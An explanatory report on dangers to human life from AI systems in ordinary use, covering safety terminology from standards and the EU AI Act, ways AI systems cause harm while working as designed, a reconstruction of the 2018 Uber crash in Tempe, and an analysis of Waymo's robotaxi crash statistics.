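# Risks to human life from AI systems in ordinary use, and how companies should manage them

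## What counts as a danger to life in ordinary use?

AI systems steer cars, flag abnormalities in medical scans and answer people's questions at home about health, work and other subjects. They can also injure or kill people, even without an attacker, a broken part or a model that has escaped its makers' control. A danger arises in ordinary use when people are using a released system for its intended purpose, or in ways its provider could foresee, and no one is trying to make it cause harm. The system may hurt the user or somebody nearby through something it does or fails to do.

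Engineers developed a vocabulary for such dangers in machinery, vehicles and household goods, and standards bodies and lawmakers have since applied much of it to AI. Most of the terms are everyday words, such as "safe", "risk" and "misuse", but several have a narrower meaning than in conversation.

### Safe, under defined conditions

A common starting point is the definition of "safe" in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It defines an AI system as safe if the system does not "under defined conditions" lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took the wording from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary from two international standards organisations, numbered TS 5723. An almost identical sentence appears in a 1998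 ISO/IEC standard on software integrity, according to SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2024), an entry in an online systems engineering handbook. The definition therefore predates today's AI and also applies to other systems, such as railway signals.

The phrase "under defined conditions" matters most. Suppose a phone assistant answers questions about over-the-counter medicines, including how much to take, how often, and what not to combine. "The assistant is safe" is incomplete because it doesn't state the conditions. A complete claim might be that the assistant is safe for adults without liver disease who ask in English about medicines sold in the United States. An engineer can test that claim, and anyone can see that it leaves out people such as children, those who ask in Spanish, and travellers with medicine from a Mexican pharmacy. A company that says only that the assistant is "safe", without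 the conditions, is claiming more than it has checked.

In driving, these operating conditions are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed an automated car. A car that can safely drive itself on a highway in clear weather may not be fit for city streets or for storms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining operating conditions for every kind of AI system. Aviation authorities already certify particular aircraft designs against particular airworthiness requirements, rather than "vehicles" in general. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have no such boundary, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their safety intractable to assess, because each application brings its own risks. The paper therefore recommends a separate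 risk assessment for every intended use. Khlaaf was writing about models of the GPT-3 generation. Newer models can do far more and so have more applications, which if anything strengthens the argument.

The provider usually writes the conditions of use and can abuse this by narrowing them to make its safety claim easier to defend. NIST partly addresses this problem under robustness, where it says a system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. Product-safety engineers go further and make suppliers responsible for dealing with predictable misuse.

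### Harm, hazard, risk and what people will tolerate

The basic terms of product safety come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which is written for the committees that draft safety standards. ISO/IEC confirmed it after a review in July 2025.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the medicines assistant, one hazard is an answer that gives too high a dose. The term can also cover text on a screen, since OPSS, the British product safety regulator, counts processes and activities as hazards along with products and substances. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the word differently. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which an AI system could cause harm, and an "AI incident" as one in which it did. Guide 51 calls the event a "hazardous event" and keeps "hazard" for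 the source.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, suppose people ask an AI assistant 40 million dosing questions in a year, and one answer in 100,000 gives a dangerous dose. That makes 400 dangerous answers. If nine in ten people check the packet before they swallow anything, 40 take the dose. If one in twenty of those suffers serious liver damage, there are two serious injuries a year.

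Now suppose that users come to trust the assistant because it is nearly always right, and only half of them still check. Injuries rise from two a year to ten, even though the software has not changed and its accuracy is 99.999 percent in both years.

Guide 51 treats a product as safe when its risks are no greater than people will tolerate, and it describes a tolerable risk as one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". It doesn't set a numerical limit, such as two injuries a year. The judgement depends partly on cost and on the gap between absolute safety and what anyone can build. ISO/IEC calls for a review of the level when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements affordable.

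Assessors may also account for a product's benefits by comparing it with similar ones. The alternatives to the assistant might be a leaflet in small print, a web search, or a pharmacist who is unavailable at night. If the assistant injures two people and those alternatives would have led to six injuries among the same users, it prevents more harm than it causes. However, the two people it injures may not be among the six who would otherwise have been injured, and nobody consulted them.

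So a product can be safe and still kill people. ISO/IEC calls it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards, and advises standards writers to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, always remains after the supplier has put its safeguards in place.

Compared with this, the definition NIST uses looks too strict for any product to satisfy. Every car journey endangers life a little, whatever conditions one defines, so on a literal reading no car is safe. The workable reading borrows the idea of a tolerable level of risk from Guide 51, which requires somebody to state that level and defend it. NIST does not supply one either, though it asks companies to give risks of serious injury or death the most urgent priority and the most thorough process.

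### Purpose, misuse and the people who get hurt

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed definitions of the roles and duties around a product, and its risk formula is nearly word for word that of Guide 51. *Article 3* of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as described in the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If the manual for the medicines assistant says "adults only" but the advertisement shows a mother with a feverish toddler, the company would struggle to argue that children were never part of the purpose. For products that come without instructions, Guide 51 relies on generally understood patterns of use.

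Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. The term does not imply blame. A father who asks for the adult dose and halves it for a six-year-old is misusing the assistant in this sense, and any pharmacist could have predicted it. ISO/IEC says suppliers should also predict the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It acknowledges that many suppliers feel their customers use the product wrongly, but asks them to design for known behaviour anyway. The AI Act also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, such as a shopping agent that reads the assistant's answer and orders the tablets.

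The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for a personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells the medicines assistant under its own brand and a pharmacy chain installs it at the counter, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, the chain would be the provider. The father at home is neither. An assessment needs both the provider's knowledge of how the model behaves and the deployer's knowledge of the customers. Many of the duties the Act gives providers and deployers do not apply yet. The European Parliament lists 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk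 systems and 2 August 2028 for those that serve as safety components in products under EU sectoral law.

AI systems often hurt people other than the user. A child may swallow a dose that a parent looked up, and a hospital patient may never learn that software read their scan. Warehouse workers share a floor with robots that their employer chose, and a pedestrian who steps in front of an automated car neither bought the car nor agreed to its use. ISO/IEC therefore starts the assessment with the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and then considers "others affected by the product". An employer can train its workers and make them wear protective equipment, but nobody can do that for passers-by, so a warning in the manual doesn't protect them.

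An AI system can endanger life indirectly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or to serious harm to health, so a wrong answer that someone acts on can qualify.

### A system can meet its specification and still kill

An AI system can harm people by doing what its makers intended. Khlaaf therefore separates safety, which is about whether a system harms anyone, from system requirements, the engineering term for what makers and customers want from it. AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that this confuses the two and gives companies a way to abdicate responsibility for safety.

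The paper illustrates the difference with an automated car that has to turn off the road. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for the turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Braking at that rate is moderate and takes about seven kilometres an hour off a vehicle's speed every second. A car that swings into the turning lane and forces a motorcyclist travelling at a legal speed to brake harder than this has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement. Nothing in the car has failed, so an engineer who searches the logs for a fault will not find one.

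The medicines assistant can also cause harm while meeting its specification. Suppose the specification asks for correct adult doses in plain language within two seconds. The assistant gives the father exactly that, he measures out half the adult dose for the six-year-old, and the child is poisoned. Engineers also use the term functional insufficiency for a limit in what a system can perceive or do that causes danger although nothing has broken. Tests against the specification check whether the product does its job, so a company can pass all of them without having asked who might get hurt while the product does it.

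Khlaaf argues that even a system with good intentions written into it needs a risk assessment, because complex systems produce harms that nobody explored beforehand. That seems right, and it means the distinction still holds when somebody writes "harm no one" into the specification. The limit of two metres per second squared does become a specification like any other once an engineer writes it down, but the difference lies in the method. A designer who starts from what the customer wants arrives at the lane change, but finding the danger to the motorcyclist requires starting from the people on the road and asking how the car could injure them.

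### Attackers, catastrophes and weapons

Safety also differs from security. In *此安全非彼安全*, Xingyu Zhao (2026) uses a definition from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm its environment may do to the system. Zhao argues that engineers should use two separate Chinese words for these ideas, where they now use one. NIST makes a similar distinction and puts the poisoning of training data, the theft of models and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model) under security. The English words also differ in meaning. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it was stressing national security and criminal misuse.

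Security and safety do overlap. In one of Zhao's examples, an attacker gets past the signature check on a car's software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception. This security breach also invalidates the argument that the car is safe. But preventing attacks is different from preventing ordinary mistakes. An attacker looks for a weak spot and adapts when the company closes it, so past injury rates are a poor guide to the next attack. People like the father with the sick child don't adapt this way, and they will make the same mistake at about the same rate next year. Even the best defences against hackers will not help them, but a company can count their mistakes and design against them.

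Companies and governments often write about three kinds of AI risk. Ordinary-use risk is the risk of harm when people use a deployed system for its intended purpose, or in ways its provider could foresee, and no one is trying to make it cause harm. Adversarial risk comes from people who deliberately attack a system or use it to do harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that causes mass casualties or comparable damage. The threshold for a catastrophe varies by law and by company.

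The labels overlap, since intent separates the first two and scale defines the third. A catastrophe could begin in ordinary use. More often, deaths from ordinary use are too scattered to count as a catastrophe in this sense, even when the total is large. For example, a product could kill a thousand people in a year, one in each of a thousand towns.

Weapons are a different case because their purpose is to cause harm, so it makes little sense to ask what level of risk their targets should tolerate. The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, in its chapter *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

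## How can an AI system injure someone while working as designed?

Engineers have long had methods for preventing injuries from parts that break. The car industry's main standard for this is ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. A typical concern is a brake controller that loses power. The standard assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as its makers intended.

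A car that has to interpret traffic can misjudge a scene even when every component works. ISO (2022) therefore publishes a companion standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, including risk from foreseeable misuse. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a cybersecurity standard covers attacks.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that engineers may decide a perception module needs only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262, but must still examine it as a source of hazards under ISO 21448.

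ISO traces an injury back through a chain of conditions. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, perhaps the angle of the sign. The functional insufficiency is the software's poor accuracy, and the hazardous behaviour is the sudden braking. For someone to be hurt, a truck must also be close behind, with a driver who can't stop in time. A flaw can therefore be present in thousands of cars for years before all the conditions occur together.

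### Routes from input to injury

ISO uses "functional insufficiency" to cover gaps in a specification as well as technical limits. Several of the routes to injury below fall under the term, and some overlap, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

In the simplest case, the system reaches a technical limit. Suppose a car's sensors can detect a person in dark clothes at 60 metres on an unlit road. At 80 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at seven metres per second squared, the car needs about 46 metres and stops in time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it needs about 69 metres and hits the person at roughly 40 kilometres an hour. The sensors perform equally well in both cases. The maker could fit better sensors or restrict the car to a lower speed at night.

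An AI system can also injure someone when it encounters a situation unlike its training data. Developers of machine learning do not write rules for recognising a person; they train a model on examples. If the examples leave out important cases, the model will be wrong, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Suppose a warehouse robot has learned from pictures of workers who are standing or walking. A worker kneels behind a trolley to pick up a dropped label. The model has to output something, and the closest match is "box". The robot's planning software allows 20 centimetres of clearance around boxes, so the robot drives past at that distance, and the worker collides with it while standing up. More data will not necessarily help. ISO/IEC warns that adding more common examples can make a model less accurate on rare but real cases, so another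 million pictures of standing workers might raise the average score but make the kneeling worker harder to recognise. Changes to the workplace or the software after release can also create situations that the training data did not cover.

A system can also pursue an objective that is a poor proxy for what matters. Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant wants answers that keep people safe, but cannot easily measure safety, so it trains the model on users' ratings. Users prefer short, confident answers, and over time the model stops asking what else they are taking. A woman with flu asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen, receives the correct figure and gives the answer five stars. She then takes that dose along with a cold remedy that also contains acetaminophen, and damages her liver. In a driving example from ISO, a cruise control's specification doesn't fully define the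 following distance, so the car drives too close to the one in front.

Decision thresholds cause harm differently, because the developer knowingly accepts some misses. Many detection systems produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. Suppose an emergency brake assesses a million objects, of which 100 are people or vehicles in the car's path. With a low threshold, the car brakes for 99 of them and also brakes hard 1,000 times needlessly. With a high threshold, it brakes for 90 and makes only ten needless stops. Raising the threshold therefore avoids 990 needless stops but misses nine more real dangers. If one needless stop in 50 injures somebody in a rear-end collision, the higher threshold prevents about 20 such injuries and is probably the better choice. If the figure is one in 500, it prevents about two and is hard to defend. The model's accuracy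 is the same at both injury rates, so the developer needs evidence about traffic to choose. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, had an annex on setting an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency braking. Hospital software that warns of sepsis involves the same trade-off.

Sometimes parts that work properly on their own are dangerous in combination. ISO gives the example of a parking brake that comes on while the automated driving function is active. Procedures can also conflict with software. Suppose a hospital buys a program that moves urgent scans to the top of a new worklist, but the night shift still works from the old one. The program flags a brain haemorrhage at 2 a.m., and nobody opens the scan until morning.

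Finally, people can be injured when someone misunderstands what a system can do. ISO distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. In direct misuse, the person's action triggers the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. In indirect misuse, the person's action makes an accident harder to prevent or survive, as when a driver falls asleep while using a system that needs constant supervision. A driver may also believe a function is on when it is off, which is called mode confusion. According to ISO, overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, adds to the problem.

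### Why failure rates for parts do not carry over

Hardware makers can run a thousand relays until they wear out and calculate their average lifetime. Individual failures are random, but the rate is fairly stable, so it is a good guide to the next batch. Backups are also useful because independent failures rarely coincide. If each of two independent sensors has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 100 million.

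Errors in software are systematic. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. If a model mistakes a kneeling worker for a box, a second copy of the model will make the same mistake with the same picture. A separately trained model is a better backup, but it may also make that mistake if its developers used the same data. Chatbot errors are systematic too, although chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. The odds of a bad answer come from the model's design and training, and are the same for every copy.

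A model's error rate also depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a model misclassifies half of all pedestrians pushing bicycles and no other pedestrians. In a town where one pedestrian in 1,000 pushes a bicycle, it misclassifies one pedestrian in 2,000. In a university town where one in 50 does, the same model misclassifies one in 100, a rate 20 times as high.

Khlaaf argues for such reasons that techniques from hardware safety do not suit AI. One of them, failure modes and effects analysis, examines how each part of a system could fail, so it can miss dangers that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf also calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. That is right about component failure rates, but a company can still get useful statistics by sampling the situations in which people use its product and counting the errors. The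 result holds for situations like those in the sample, and it doesn't explain what caused any error.

### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet, which it calls scenarios, into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is hazardous if it causes the car to behave dangerously. If engineers have found that low sun blinds a car's camera, driving that car west at sunset belongs in area 2. If the camera also fails to detect people against certain patterned walls, and nobody has noticed, that scenario belongs in area 3. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

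Engineers deal with area 2 by changing the design, restricting when the function can operate, or handing control to the driver, and then they test again. They have to search for area 3 scenarios, using long road trials, simulation and monitoring of cars already in use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method in which software generates layouts with features such as clutter and narrow passages, and a simulator runs a navigation system through them. When the system breaks a safety limit, engineers have found an area 3 scenario. It moves to area 2 because it is now known, and to area 1 once they have fixed it. A good search therefore makes the list of known dangers longer, at least for a time, so a manager who judges safety by the length of that list will penalise the teams that search most thoroughly.

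The number of scenarios in an area is also a poor measure of risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that a safety argument must include how likely each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. One blind spot at ordinary junctions may kill more people than 1,000 unusual scenarios that a car meets once a decade.

It is hard to know when a car has been tested enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios, the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard is a sound way to organise the work, but a company can follow it carefully and still be wrong about area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, so following it does not prove that a car is safe.

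### The crash in Tempe

Several of these routes combined in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, so this was a test rather than ordinary use. The crash is too old to be evidence about today's driverless cars, but it is worth studying because investigators reconstructed the software's outputs to within a fraction of a second.

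The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and computers. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon afterwards.

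| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
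| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans to slow gradually |
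| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never settled on classifying her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Two design decisions explain most of this. First, each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been and treated her as stationary until it had tracked her a little longer. Second, it predicted movement from an assumed goal, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. As she walked across the road, the software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

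A correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, though signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, a pedestrian crossing the road here would be a known danger (area 2), although ISO had not yet published even the standard's forerunner. The repeated reclassification of someone pushing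 a bicycle may have been an unknown danger (area 3).

Uber told investigators that it suppressed emergency braking because it feared violent manoeuvres in response to dangers that did not exist. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than seven metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than five metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it held back its planned braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

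Removing the pause alone would have made little difference. Within Uber's limits, braking for 1.2 seconds would have cut the car's speed by about 8 mph, and the car lost about 4 mph anyway because it was slowing for a turn. The system took much longer, 4.4 seconds, to recognise an emergency after the first detection, and the car covered nearly 90 metres in that time.

The Volvo XC90's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also re-created the crash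 on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator to stop the car, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The operator's inattention explains why nobody stopped the car, but not why its design left it needing a person to stop it.

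Uber's technical repairs all changed that design. Engineers made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, and they kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. They removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. They also moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show what would have happened at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

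## How safe are driverless cars, and how is that measured?

Several companies now carry passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest of these robotaxi services in the United States. It also publishes the most about its crashes, so most of the evidence on driverless cars is about Waymo. Unlike the test car in Tempe, its robotaxis have no operator on board. Remote staff can give a car information in confusing situations, but the car does the driving.

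Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.01 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 0.21 per million miles in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
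|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The rates cover crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to people outside the Waymo as well as inside it. Intersections account for the largest part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes there, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 404. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 injury crashes against an expected 169), in which a Waymo can be hit while stopped at a red light.

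### Building the human benchmark

Waymo produces this analysis itself, using its own mileage figures, and has a stake in the result. But it doesn't choose which crashes to count, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires operators of automated cars to report their crashes, including any with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo lists the report numbers it used so that others can repeat the calculation, and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

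Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human statistics, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo adds only one to Waymo's. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are on Waymo's measure.

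The company also adjusts for location, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more often. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their citywide rate is 1.75. If robotaxis drive three quarters of their miles downtown, they should be compared with a rate of 3.25, which is what human drivers would have with the same mix of streets.

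Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the human rate for any-injury crashes by about 1.47 (100/68). It doesn't correct the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy airbags. If some of those go unreported too, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

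Another rule may favour Waymo. A robotaxi crash counts as a serious-injury crash only when a police report confirms a serious injury or a death. If Waymo can't obtain the report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown".

The comparison also has gaps. It covers only surface streets, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and includes almost no driving in snow. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane in the rain. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, by the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that just over two minutes later an SUV tried to drive around the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the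 truck complained of back pain. Police records don't count untouched vehicles for human drivers either, so the rule is the same for both, but it excludes a kind of harm that cautious driverless cars may cause more often than people do.

### What three crashes can show

A rate of 0.01 is too heavily rounded for much analysis, but we can estimate the number of serious crashes from Waymo's other figures. The company reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.82 percent. The benchmark prediction is therefore about 58 crashes, and the cars had about three.

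Three crashes is a small count, and luck could have made it smaller or larger. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would average m crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The averages reasonably compatible with a count of three, using the standard 95 percent interval, run from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent.

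By this rough test, Waymo would have to be overstating the human rate by a factor of more than six before chance could plausibly explain the difference. A few crashes with missing police reports would not change the conclusion either, because six serious crashes instead of three would still be about 90 percent fewer than expected.

Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have had about a one in 20,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two, so the same fleet would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

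The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes crashes are independent, but every Waymo runs closely related software, and a bad update could cause the same mistake across the fleet. Waymo also pools all its driverless miles to date, so the average covers older versions of the software as well as the current one.

### Checks by outsiders

The most thorough independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its methods differed from Waymo's. The researchers read the narratives of robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They did not estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

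The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, such as a car running over small debris. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be at least possibly worth reporting to the police. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of those 159, over about 50 million miles.

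Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68 percent fewer. The 95 percent interval runs from 60 to 75 percent fewer. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common. Waymos were 91 percent less likely per mile to run into the back of another vehicle in a two-vehicle crash. The study had too little data on some road users. Waymos had only three crashes with cyclists, so their true rate could be well below the human one or more than three times as high.

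Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in police records. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its benchmark, as the company reports, but about 47 percent below the police-record figure. The comparison with police records is harsh on Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only those human crashes that reached the police.

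Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so they had fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the difference in injury rates, because airbag deployments are also far less common and don't depend on whether anyone is in the car. It is also a real benefit if an empty car hits a wall and nobody gets hurt. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel such benefits by adding traffic. At Waymo's published injury rates, however, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injuries rose.

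Insurance claims are another measure of safety, because they reflect who had to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Claims for bodily injury were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general. They were 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

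Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction. When a Waymo made a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted the car off. The clearest exception came in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. It had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly there at drop-off time.

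The companies write these crash reports themselves, so the classification may be biased towards Waymo. Still, the mandatory crash counts, the insurance claims and the IIHS study all favour Waymo by a wide margin, and each has different weaknesses. Waymo's cars therefore probably injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can drive many miles without one. Suppose a fleet averages r fatal crashes per mile and drives n miles. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance that it has none is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of having no fatal crashes would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after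 n miles without a fatal crash, a result they call the rule of three.

In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars now cover more than four million miles a week, according to a June company update (Waymo, 2026). By the end of that month, their total was about one week's driving short of 275 million miles.

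They had not covered it without a death, however. At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo.

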